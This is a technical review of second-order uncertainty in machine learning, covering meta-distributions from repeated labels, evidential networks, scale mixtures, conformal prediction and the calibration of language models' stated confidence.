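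Snapshots can also add a meta-distribution to an ordinary classifier after training:

1. Sort new cases into groups by the classifier's prediction.
2. Collect a k-snapshot for each case.
3. Use the label frequencies in a group's snapshots as the meta-distribution for every case in that group.

The number of snapshots needed rises steeply with the number of classes and the number of labels per snapshot. For yes-or-no labels in pairs, the paper's formula guarantees an average error of at most 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 1,000 snapshots per group. With ten classes, the same guarantee takes about 8,200 snapshots per group if each has two labels, and nearly 13 million if each has ten. Fewer may be enough in practice.

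Ahdritz and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled independently by at least 50 people. They trained a classifier on ordinary single labels and sorted the photographs into 100 groups by the classifier's preferred class and confidence. They used half the photographs to build the meta-distributions and the other half to test them. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, with a clear benefit beyond k = 2. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, and people found them easy to identify. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

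Second-order calibration, like ordinary calibration, doesn't make a forecast useful. A model could give every photograph the same meta-distribution, the distribution of p over the whole collection. It would be perfectly second-order calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't distinguish a clear photograph from a blurry one.

### Training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict two labels for the same input. The network can use the first label when it predicts the second, which they call cheating. If it already knows the true probabilities, the first label gives it no further information. Otherwise, the first label shows which kind of input this is likely to be. The variance of p for a label y is:

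V(y) = P(y) × [P(y again, given y) − P(y)]

Suppose the network gives "dog" a 60% chance, and 70% once it has seen one person answer "dog". Then V is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.06, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when its means and covariances are second-order calibrated, so ordinary methods for improving calibration can be applied to pairs.

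They tested this on CIFAR-10H by comparing each method's stated variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each photograph. The table gives the averages, summed over classes.

| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
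| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that approximates a Bayesian method called a Gaussian process. The ensemble's stated variance was about a quarter of its squared error on the first task and a tenth on the second. Its ordinary calibration error was about the same on both, so a standard check would have missed the change. The pair-trained networks also did best when Johnson and colleagues compared stated and actual values within 100 bins. However, some of these networks overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

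Pairs can also correct a network that isn't well calibrated. Let p̂ be its stated probability, p the true probability, and y₁ and y₂ two independent labels. The average of (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) is exactly (p − p̂)², because the random parts of the two labels cancel. If p̂ is 0.5 and p is 0.8, the product averages 0.09. With a single label, (y − 0.5)² is 0.25 whatever p is. Over a calibration set, Johnson and colleagues average the ratio of this product to the stated variance, then use an upper confidence limit on that average to rescale the variance.

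The resulting intervals for p are valid without assumptions about its distribution, but they are wide. A standard deviation of 5 points gives a 95% interval of about ±22 points, compared with ±10 for a bell curve. The 95% is also an average over inputs, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular scan.

A further experiment separates variety in wording from uncertainty about the facts. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Suppose the model gives a statement a 10% chance. If it has learned the digit and could phrase its answer in ten ways, showing it the statement once doesn't raise the chance that the statement appears again. If it hasn't learned the digit, showing it the statement does raise that chance. The test uses the ratio of the statement's probability before it is shown to its probability afterwards.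 If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus this ratio. The observed share was usually slightly below this limit. But for a few malformed statements the ratio, which should never exceed 1, was 10,000 or more, so the model was badly miscalibrated on them.

### Correcting the mean and the spread together

A model with continuous outputs rarely gives exactly the same mean m and variance σ² twice, so there are no ready-made groups in which to count double positives. Ahdritz and colleagues use bins. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* instead adds a little random noise to both outputs, so that similar predictions overlap. It then fits two smooth functions of the noisy outputs:

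- η₁, the frequency of a positive first label
- η₂, the frequency of two positive labels

The second-order calibration error compares these with what the model stated:

CE₂ = E|η₁ − m| + E|η₂ − (m² + σ²)|

With n pairs, the error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and the paper proves that no method can achieve a faster rate than 1/√n. This guarantee covers only the noisy version of the model, so that is the version to deploy. Without the noise or some other restriction, even unlimited data might not make the estimate accurate.

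The same two functions provide a correction. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a simple curve that converts a classifier's scores into better probabilities. The second-order version replaces m with η₁ and σ² with η₂ − η₁². In one simulation, the researchers trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, so the networks' disagreement was a poor measure of the true variance. A correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between stated and true variance from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced CE₂ from 0.37 to 0.04.

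Another simulation shows why the size of the variance can matter even when its ranking is right. A clinic decides which borderline patients to refer to specialists, and the net benefit of a referral is 2(p − 1/2)² − 0.06. Most of these patients have a p near 1/2, so the net benefit of referring them is negative. The rest have a hidden subtype, with a p near 0.12 or 0.88, but the model's mean for them is also 1/2. Its variance for this group is about 0.06, but the true variance is about 0.145, so the calculated net benefit is 0.06 instead of 0.23. The uncorrected model ranks the patients correctly, but a clinic that required a net benefit of 0.1 would refer almost none of the patients it should.

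The fourth experiment used real labels from a weather-sentiment dataset, with 20 votes on each of 300 items. The researchers tried to find the items on which two new workers would disagree, which happens with probability 2(p − p²). Among the top 5% of items, the second-order correction found 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 for a correction of the mean alone and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. However, they constructed the model's scores themselves, in a pattern that made the ambiguous items detectable only from both scores together. The result therefore shows that the correction can use such information when it is present, but not whether a real model's σ² contains it.

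### Where repeated labels come from

Crowdsourcing is the most common source of multiple labels per input, since a researcher can show one photograph to many people. Ahdritz and colleagues also mention training a small model to imitate a large one, which can supply as many labels per input as the researcher wants. In both cases p describes the labeller, as when 70% of doctors would recommend a cast for a given scan. Pairs of opinions show how that percentage varies between scans, but doctors who share a mistaken rule can agree and be wrong about the patient.

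The labels must also be independent. Suppose every scan is ambiguous, but the second doctor copies the first one's answer 20% of the time. The share of double positives rises from 25% to 30%, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, although the true value is zero.

Repeated measurements allow a similar check on a scale parameter. Suppose a laboratory has many instruments and knows the true value of what they measure. Heavy tails in the pooled errors could mean that σ differs between instruments, or that every instrument has the same heavy-tailed noise. One error per instrument can't distinguish these explanations, but two independent errors, e₁ and e₂, can:

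Var(σ²) = E[e₁²e₂²] − E[e²]²

This gives 2.56 − 1.56 = 1 if σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and zero if all the instruments have the same noise. The formula assumes that no instrument is biased, because bias would also make both of an instrument's errors large. We can check this with the average of e₁e₂, which is zero without bias and positive with it. A few very large errors can dominate these averages, so the estimate needs a long record.

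### A test that uses single labels

*Can we trust our models?* proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration, which needs only one label per case. Let φ be a probability drawn from the model's meta-distribution, and let P be the actual frequency of the event among cases with that same meta-distribution. The criterion is:

E[(P − φ)²] = Var(φ)

This looks like a test of the stated variance. But P is a fixed number for these cases, so we can expand the left-hand side:

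E[(P − φ)²] = (P − E[φ])² + Var(φ)

Var(φ) cancels, leaving P = E[φ]. The paper's proof includes this step. The criterion therefore requires the mean of every meta-distribution the model outputs to be right, but it doesn't require the spread to be right. In the X-ray example, a model would pass on either set of scans whether its meta-distribution put all its weight on p = 1/2 or split it equally between p = 0 and p = 1.

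The criterion is still stricter than ordinary calibration. It would detect a model whose errors for narrow and wide spreads cancel on average. If a model passes, its spread gives no further information about the outcome once the mean is known.

The paper's error measure has the same limitation. In its exact form, it equals the average squared gap between P and E[φ]. In practice, an analyst has to sort cases into cells with similar predictions from every member of an ensemble, and this sorting can add error. Suppose two members predict 20% and 80% for some scans, and 80% and 20% for others. If one cell contains equal numbers of both and half the labels are positive, each member's average prediction is 50%, which matches the frequency. The squared error is then zero but the stated variance is 0.09, so the measured error is 0.09 even though the mean prediction is right.

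This may explain some of the results on CIFAR-10, which was split into ten yes-or-no tasks. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had errors of 0.03 to 0.04 on every task. An error of 0.04 would correspond to a typical gap of 20 percentage points between frequency and mean, but the forests' ordinary calibration error averaged only about 3 points. Each forest had 100 trees, which can disagree in more ways than 100 cells can separate. The paper proves that this problem disappears as the cells shrink and the data and the ensemble grow.

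Ensembles of neural networks had errors of 0.01 or less on the same tasks. This is evidence that their means were about right, but it can't rule out the fault that Johnson and colleagues found with paired labels, which was that an ensemble's variance was a quarter of its squared error.

### Events that happen once

Ahdritz and colleagues accept that their method can't apply to patients' health outcomes, because each patient has only one. Single outcomes can still show that a model's predicted spread of true risks is too small. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 50% risk and predicts that their true risks hardly vary. If the event happens to 30% of the younger half and 70% of the older half, the true risks have a standard deviation of at least 20 percentage points.

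Two patients from the same group, such as a hospital, can also stand in for two labels. The resulting variance includes differences between hospitals but not differences between patients within each one, so it is also a lower limit. Similarly, if a model puts every risk in a group between 40% and 60%, and the event happens to 70% of a large group, some of the risks must be outside that range.

With only one outcome per patient, the data can't show that a stated spread is too large, unless it exceeds m(1 − m), the maximum for a mean of m. Any such data could have arisen if every outcome had been certain in advance. The true probabilities would then all be 0 or 1, and their spread would equal that maximum. A medical model could therefore label nearly all of its uncertainty epistemic and pass every check on its outcomes, even if most of that uncertainty were due to chance.

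## Does a distribution over the scale improve calibration or hide overconfidence?

Few datasets have the repeated labels needed to check a meta-distribution directly, so most users judge it by the averaged forecasts it produces. Theory and experiments both give reasons to expect these forecasts to be better calibrated. But forecasts can have the right width on average and still be overconfident in half the cases, or have the wrong centre in all of them.

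### Exact coverage, averaged over the prior

Suppose σ really is a random draw from the prior, which is the meta-distribution a forecaster holds before seeing any data. The data D and the next outcome y then come from bell curves with that σ. For each possible D, a forecaster who uses the same prior and the same bell curves can calculate an interval I(D) that contains y with 95% probability. Averaging over everything D could have been gives:

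P(y ∈ I(D)) = E[P(y ∈ I(D) | D)] = 0.95

This holds exactly for any amount of data, including none, and at any confidence level. A forecaster who plugs in a single estimate of σ has no such guarantee, which is why treating s as the true σ after four past errors gave an interval that covered only 88%.

The guarantee holds only if the prior and the bell curves are right. A forecaster with no data who believes σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 gives a 95% interval of ±2.47. If the larger value is actually 2, that interval covers only 89% of outcomes. If both values are right but the larger one occurs 80% of the time, the interval covers 92%. A network can learn its meta-distribution from thousands of cases, but only tests on new cases can show whether it has learned the right one.

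### Results from trained networks

Detlefsen and colleagues tested a network that outputs an inverse-gamma distribution over the variance on 13 public datasets. They compared it with an ordinary variance network, an ensemble, two approximate Bayesian methods and Gaussian processes. They scored each method by its average log-likelihood on test cases, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The table shows results for six of the datasets.

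| Dataset | Ordinary variance network | Ensemble | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −4.23 | −3.06 | −1.78 |
| Energy | −3.78 | −1.48 | −1.68 |
| Power plant | −4.26 | −2.77 | −1.19 |
| Protein | −2.95 | −2.80 | −2.83 |
| Wine (red) | −1.19 | −0.93 | 1.21 |
| Year | −5.21 | −3.42 | −3.01 |

The combined method had the best score on nine of the 13 datasets and nearly tied with the ensemble on another, Protein. The ordinary variance network had the worst score on 12. The neural networks' typical errors were similar on most datasets, so the distributions they placed around their predictions must account for much of the difference in scores.

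The meta-distribution accounts for only part of the improvement. It is one of four changes in the combined method, and one of the two most useful. None of the four made the results worse on its own, and using all of them together worked best.

A higher log-likelihood doesn't always mean better calibration. On the red wine data, the combined method's typical error was 0.68. A normal forecast with one fixed σ and errors of that size can't average a log-likelihood above about −1.03, yet the combined method reached 1.21. Part of the gain may come from the quality scores being whole numbers. A Student-t distribution can put a narrow spike on a common score, and its heavy tails limit the penalty when the spike is in the wrong place. That would raise the log-likelihood without making the intervals more useful.

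Detlefsen and colleagues tested predicted variances against more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, taking the variance across years as the true variance for each date. The combined method had the smallest average error in its variances, closely followed by the ensemble and the Gaussian process. The ordinary variance network and the two approximate Bayesian methods severely underestimated the variance.

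### Financial returns

In *Quantifying neural network uncertainty under volatility clustering*, Wong, Chan and Azizi (2024) applied a scale mixture to returns on cryptocurrencies and US shares. Large price movements tend to come in bursts, so a forecast of tomorrow's spread has to follow recent volatility. The average return is also close to zero and much smaller than the standard deviation of returns, so the spread matters more than the centre. They therefore dropped deep evidential regression's distribution over the centre and kept only a gamma distribution on the factor that scales the variance.

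This gives a Student-t distribution with three free parameters, all of which the likelihood can determine. The network takes recent returns and the logarithms of their squares as input, and uses a separate subnetwork for each parameter. Wong and colleagues report that the separate subnetworks were crucial for making the predicted uncertainty track the forecast errors. Averaging several models made the forecasts more accurate but barely changed the predicted uncertainty. Wong and colleagues conclude that the scale mixture offers a good trade-off between complexity and accuracy. As with Detlefsen and colleagues, the network's design accounts for part of the success.

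The way Wong and colleagues divide the variance is less convincing. A Student-t with a scale of 1 and six degrees of freedom has a variance of 1.5. They approximate the aleatoric part by the squared scale, which is 1, and call the remaining 0.5 epistemic. But the model treats the centre as known, so the average variance of its bell curves is the full 1.5. In the exact decomposition, uncertainty about the centre therefore contributes nothing, and the 0.5 is the error of the approximation. This doesn't affect the predictive distribution, which an investor can use without dividing its variance.

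More recent work has mostly compared one kind of second layer with another. Ni and colleagues, who use possibility functions, report that their method matches or beats leading second-order methods. They tested it on ordinary and fine-grained image classification, datasets where some classes are rare, detection of unfamiliar data, and language models. These results are more useful for choosing between second layers than for judging whether a second layer improves on a well-trained network without one.

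### Two groups behind one interval

The 95% coverage is guaranteed only on average over values of σ, so coverage at a particular σ can be higher or lower. If σ is 0.5, the interval ±2.47 extends almost five standard deviations each way and contains practically every outcome. If σ is 1.5, it contains 90% of outcomes.

Suppose one σ holds for an entire record of 1,000 errors. The forecaster expects 50 misses on average but will see either none or about 100, so coverage will be about 100% or about 90% rather than 95%. Using ±2.47 is reasonable at the start, when the forecaster has no way to know which σ applies, but it becomes a mistake once the forecaster can tell from dozens of errors.

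If σ instead differs between two equally large groups of cases, such as summer and winter forecasts, the intervals have exactly 95% coverage overall. An analyst who pools the cases will find nothing wrong, however many there are. But the winter intervals miss twice as often as stated, and the summer ones are two and a half times wider than necessary. Someone who knew the season could use ±0.98 in summer and ±2.94 in winter, which would give 95% coverage in both seasons with intervals 21% narrower on average.

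The mixture still improves on a normal forecast with σ = 1, the average of the two values. That forecast's 95% intervals are ±1.96, which cover 81% of winter outcomes and 90% of all outcomes. The mixture corrects the pooled coverage completely and halves the share of winter outcomes that fall outside the intervals. But it also removes the evidence of a problem, since a pooled coverage of 90% would have prompted an analyst to look further.

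### The right squared error around the wrong centre

A wide distribution can also compensate for a bad centre. Suppose a model's forecasts are always centred 2 units too low, and the outcomes vary around the true centre with a variance of 1. Measured from the forecast, the errors are normal with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. If the model states a variance of 5, the mean squared standardised error is:

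(2² + 1)/5 = 1

An analyst hopes to see exactly this value, yet every forecast is biased. The 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes, but the 50% intervals cover only 31%. About 98% of outcomes are above the stated centre.

The biased forecast's log score is worse than the correct forecast's by ½ log 5 on average, or 0.80 nats (the unit when the score uses natural logarithms). For a typical outcome, the correct forecast gives a probability density more than twice as high as the biased one does.

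Widening the distribution was still an improvement. With the same wrong centre and a variance of 1, the average loss would be 2 nats. A variance of 5 minimises the loss for this centre, so a network that can adjust only its spread will settle there. Adding 2 to every forecast would remove the whole loss and allow intervals less than half as wide, but the better score does not show that this correction is possible.

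### What sets an evidential network's spread?

The distinction between a good forecast and a good explanation also applies to evidential networks, which output a meta-distribution directly. Their averaged predictions can be accurate even if the spread of the meta-distribution doesn't measure a lack of knowledge. Checking whether it does requires a reference to compare the spread with.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution for judging whether a model represents its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. If many ordinary networks were each trained on a different training set of the same size from the same source, their predictions for a given input would differ. The distribution of those predictions is the reference, and it should narrow as the training sets get larger.

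They prove results for three kinds of training:

- **Penalising the error of the averaged prediction.** With Dirichlet outputs or the four outputs of deep evidential regression, several meta-distributions fit equally well. With counts and a gamma distribution, only one fits best, but it is chosen because it describes the variation in the counts, so it needn't resemble the reference.
- **Penalising the average error over the meta-distribution.** For a sufficiently flexible network, one of the best solutions puts all its weight on a single prediction, even if the training set is small.
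- **Adding a penalty for too little uncertainty.** This prevents the collapse, but the weight of the penalty, λ, then sets a total "uncertainty budget" for the training cases. For any source of data, some value of λ makes the meta-distribution differ from the reference for some input.

The last result is weak on its own, because another λ might give a good match. Jürgens and colleagues tested six values, from 0 to 0.5, on artificial yes-or-no data. The true probability followed a sine curve, and the training inputs covered only half of the test range. They estimated the reference by training on 100 different datasets. For every λ, the meta-distributions stayed fairly far from the reference, inside and outside the range of the training data.

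They then trained networks from 40 random starts on the same 1,000 cases. Without the extra penalty, networks trained on the averaged prediction reached very different meta-distributions. Networks trained on the average error kept becoming more certain, and their outputs were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. The penalty made both kinds of network more stable.

A Bayesian could object that a distribution over imagined training sets is the wrong standard for a state of belief. Jürgens and colleagues accept that their reference distribution isn't the one true account of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the network and the training method. But an evidential output is also hard to defend as a state of belief when it varies with the random initialization and λ while the data stay the same.

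### A target that doesn't depend on the amount of data

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* derives exactly what a large class of evidential classifiers learns. Several training methods that researchers had justified in different ways turn out to be equivalent. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, they all fit this target:

Dirichlet(α₀ + p/λ)

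Here α₀ is a starting value, usually 1 for every class, and p is the list of true class probabilities. The formula doesn't include the number of training cases.

Suppose a photograph has an 80% chance of the label "dog" and 10% each for "wolf" and "fox". If λ is 0.01, the target is Dirichlet(81, 11, 11), and the dog probability has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the modeller raises λ to 0.1, the target becomes Dirichlet(9, 2, 2) and the standard deviation triples to 12 points, though the data haven't changed. The mean dog probability also falls from 79% to 69%, so the larger λ makes the averaged prediction underconfident.

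The paper then compares such classifiers trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data. Accuracy rose with more data, but the epistemic uncertainty on test photographs stayed almost constant. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although randomness in the labels can't depend on a training setting.

Evidential networks are still often good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The paper explains this by comparing them with an existing type of detector that learns to give familiar inputs a large total score. A small λ creates a large target for the training data, and across four values from 0.0001 to 0.1, smaller was always better for detection. A user who wants a 95% interval needs uncertainties of the right size, but a detector only has to rank photographs by how unfamiliar they are. Jürgens and colleagues similarly point out that uncertainties don't need to be the right size to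 rank cases.

The paper also states that the 2022 proofs by Bengs and colleagues mistakenly set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to zero, when it should be minus infinity. The mistake concerns losses that include an entropy penalty. The earlier result that the average error favours a single point does not involve entropy, so it still holds. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes more broadly that no loss seems to reward honest second-order reports the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities.

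### Bias that no spread includes

Even a meta-distribution that matched the reference would be incomplete. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that the spread of predictions across training runs measures only their variance. If every run makes the same mistake, the spread is small.

They demonstrate this with artificial data whose curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left, and smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. An ensemble of networks failed to learn the rapid oscillations because regularisation, which discourages overly complicated fits, smoothed them out. On the left, the ensemble reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty when it should have reported the reverse.

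The explanation is the same as in the earlier example, where the centre was 2 units too low. A variance output learns the squared errors around the network's own centre, so it settles near the noise variance plus the squared bias. The forecast may be wide enough, but the variance output counts a correctable bias as noise. A user who takes it as a measure of noise alone will conclude that more data or a better network can't help.

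Jiménez and colleagues also divide the variance into two sources. Procedural uncertainty comes from random choices in training, such as the initial weights and data order. Data uncertainty comes from having seen one particular training set. Members of an ordinary ensemble all use the same training set, so their disagreement can reflect only procedural uncertainty. To measure both, they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The disagreement in a ten-member ensemble was smaller than the spread across those 200 networks.

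Bayesian networks, dropout and evidential methods also gave estimates below the reference. Estimates were still too small when each ensemble member was trained on a resampled version of the dataset, which should capture some of the data uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and measuring bias separately on cases the model hasn't seen.

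### What the defenders say

Supporters of second-order methods accept much of this criticism. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that second-order measures represent ignorance better than a single distribution does, and that evidence for their advantage is growing. It also says that existing methods fail to model second-order uncertainty efficiently and calls for alternatives to Bayesian networks and ensembles, so on this view the faults lie in current methods rather than in the idea of a second layer.

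Some researchers have tried to repair the methods, as Ni and colleagues did with possibility functions. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* proposes training several models on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to imitate their predictions. The epistemic uncertainty then falls as data accumulate. This method also did best or nearly best at detecting unfamiliar photographs and identifying wrong labels, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. However, it requires training several models first, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of evidential networks.

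A more modest defence is that many users need only the total uncertainty, not its separate parts. Wong and colleagues want the total uncertainty of a return, and Detlefsen and colleagues describe total predictive uncertainty as a "lesser but more feasible goal". This defence is sound, because the criticisms mostly concern what the spread of the meta-distribution means, and the averaged forecast can still be tested against outcomes like any other. But a second layer then has to produce better forecasts than simpler methods do.

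### Cheaper corrections

Training the variance network better is one alternative to putting a distribution over the scale. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) describes how training can focus on regions the network fits well early on and neglect the others. In 1994, Nix and Weigend warned that the variance could overfit and recommended a warm-up phase before training the variance output. Outperforming only a badly trained variance network is therefore weak evidence that a distribution over the scale helps.

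Rescaling takes even less work. The modeller calculates the mean squared standardised error on held-out cases and multiplies every σ by its square root. This corrects the overall width but leaves the shape unchanged. It also would not correct the forecasts centred 2 units too low, because their mean squared standardised error is already 1.

Conformal prediction avoids assuming any shape. A common version has four steps:

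1. Set aside n cases that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each case, calculate a score such as |y − μ|/σ, the size of the error in stated standard deviations.
3. For 95% intervals, sort the scores and find the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, use the interval μ ± qσ.

The method assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 95%. With 99 old cases, q is the 95th smallest score. Even if the model is badly wrong, the intervals will have the right coverage, although they may be very wide.

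The next table shows these corrections applied to the earlier example, in which σ is 0.5 for half the cases and 1.5 for the other half, but the model always outputs 1. The figures are for a held-out set large enough to make sampling error negligible. The last column gives the coverage if σ then rises to 3 in a new setting.

| Method | 95% interval | All cases | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 | New setting, σ = 3 |
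|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | ±1.96 | 90% | 100% | 81% | 49% |
| rescaling | ±2.19 | 93% | 100% | 86% | 53% |
| scale mixture | ±2.47 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 59% |
| conformal prediction | ±2.47 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 59% |
| conformal, each group separately | ±0.98 or ±2.94 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 67% with the wider interval |

Conformal prediction needs no meta-distribution to find the same interval as the mixture, but it has the same fault. Calibrating each group separately fixes this only if the modeller knows the groups and has enough cases in each.

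The two methods differ most when data are scarce or the required confidence is very high. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 cases for a finite 95% interval and 999 for a 99.9% interval. With the four past errors from the earlier example, the highest level at which it gives a finite interval is 80%. The Student-t distribution gives intervals at every level from four errors because it assumes that the errors are normal. A meta-distribution is most useful when there are too few cases for conformal prediction, but its assumptions are also hardest to check then.

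For the biased forecasts, conformal prediction gives an interval of about ±3.64, which has the right coverage but the wrong centre. Using signed errors to set separate lower and upper limits gives an interval from 0.04 to 3.96 above the stated centre, which is exactly right. This works because the bias is the same in every case. If all the members of an ensemble shared the bias, the differences between their forecasts would not reveal it.

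Jiménez and colleagues regard conformal prediction as a complement to epistemic uncertainty estimates, since it doesn't try to separate chance from lack of knowledge. An analyst can combine the two by using the model's second layer to set the relative widths of the prediction intervals and conformal prediction to set their overall size.

### When the cases change

None of the corrections in the table works after σ changes to 3, because the width of each was fitted to the old cases. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the new cases aren't exchangeable with the old ones, and the mixture's guarantee fails because its prior gave no weight to σ = 3.

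Changes that affect only the mix of cases are easier to handle. If the same two groups remain but 80% of the new cases have σ = 1.5, the interval ±2.47 covers 92%. A modeller who knows the new proportions can give the held-out cases from that group four times the weight of the others, which widens the interval to ±2.79 and restores 95% coverage. Reweighting works here because the errors within each group still behave as before.

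A meta-distribution can partly protect against a change that the modeller can imagine but hasn't observed. Suppose the modeller gives σ = 3 a 10% chance and divides the rest equally between 0.5 and 1.5. The 95% interval becomes ±3.05, and coverage in the new setting rises from 59% to 69%. If the change never comes, the intervals are nearly a quarter wider than they needed to be and cover 98% of outcomes. The 10% is a judgement about the future, so the modeller can't confirm it from the old record or from a calibration test on that record.

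Ensemble members may disagree more about unfamiliar inputs, which can provide a warning that rescaling can't. But the size of the disagreement has no guaranteed relation to the size of the error. In the paired-label tests described earlier, the ensemble's squared error nearly tripled on the harder task, while its predicted variance stayed the same.

### Checks for concealed errors

The average signed error is the quickest check for bias. With forecasts centred 2 units too low, 100 cases give an average error of 2 with a standard error of 0.1. If half the forecasts are 2 too low and the other half 2 too high, the overall average is zero, so the analyst also has to average the errors within each season, region or other known group. If these averages show a bias, the analyst should correct the centre before widening the distribution.

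To find out whether the second layer adds information about individual cases, an analyst can replace its case-by-case degrees of freedom with one number fitted to all cases, then compare log scores on new data. If the score doesn't get worse, the improvement came from using a Student-t distribution and not from anything the network learned about particular inputs. The analyst can do the same for σ, and should also compare the model with a rescaled normal forecast that has the same centres. The comparison is worth repeating with the CRPS, for the reason given in the wine example.

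Retraining can test whether the stated spread measures epistemic uncertainty. If it does, the spread should shrink when the training set grows from 1,000 cases to 10,000, and stay roughly the same when the modeller changes only λ or the random start. Training networks on separate parts of the data also shows how much their predictions vary. If the stated spread is smaller than that variation, the model is overconfident at the second level. Passing this test doesn't rule out a bias that all the networks share.

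A meta-distribution over a shared σ also predicts how errors will differ between groups, and an analyst can check this. Suppose 40 hospitals each have 200 cases, and the model gives each hospital an equal chance of σ = 0.5 or σ = 1.5. If every hospital uses an interval of ±2.47, about half of them should see no misses and the rest about 20 each. If all 40 see about 10, the pooled coverage is still 95%, but the hospitals don't differ as the model predicts. The heavy tails then come from variation within each hospital, and the model greatly exaggerates the risk that one hospital will have many large errors at once.

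## Can language models say how far to trust their own confidence?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token before each step. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence in an answer, as in "I am 80% sure that the answer is Canberra". A second-order confidence would indicate how far to trust the 80%, for example with a range of 60% to 90% for how often such answers are right. Token probabilities and stated confidences are level 1 outputs, while a second-order confidence is level 2.

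### When token probabilities are calibrated

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, with a log penalty on each prediction. Suppose it gives its preferred option 70% on many multiple-choice questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the average penalty, so training should remove the error if the model can easily learn the adjustment. The whole answer to each of these questions is one token, so calibrated token probabilities are also calibrated probabilities of being right.

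A model can word the same answer in many ways when its answers are longer. It might give 30% to "Paris", 25% to "It's Paris" and 20% to "The capital of France is Paris", so its total confidence in Paris is 75%. To correct an error in that total, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, which it can do only if it can predict which answer it will give before it generates the wording.

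In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose this as the condition for calibration of meaning. They prove part of the argument and support the rest with experiments. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly, including small ones, were well calibrated.

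Calibration often failed when the model reasoned step by step before answering, because it couldn't predict its answer in advance. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. The most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but many samples had a different answer.

Further training to follow instructions and please users can also worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The chat versions were more accurate on average (73% versus 68%), but their token probabilities had an expected calibration error of 22 percentage points, versus 6 for the base versions.

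### What models say about their own answers

A model's stated confidence reflects more than its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that in Gemma 3, a Google model, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when four models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities. However, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

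Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested stated confidence by showing a model each of a question's four options in turn and asking how likely that option was to be right. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, they added up to about 198% to 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. When it presented the same options as a user's answers, the total was about 135% to 243%.

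These totals show overconfidence without an answer key. The average confidence per option should be 25%, but it was between 50% and 79% when the options were presented as the model's own answers and between 34% and 61% when they were presented as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting an answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is, which reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Most of their experiments used open-weight models. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its own answers, by 8 to 22 percentage points.

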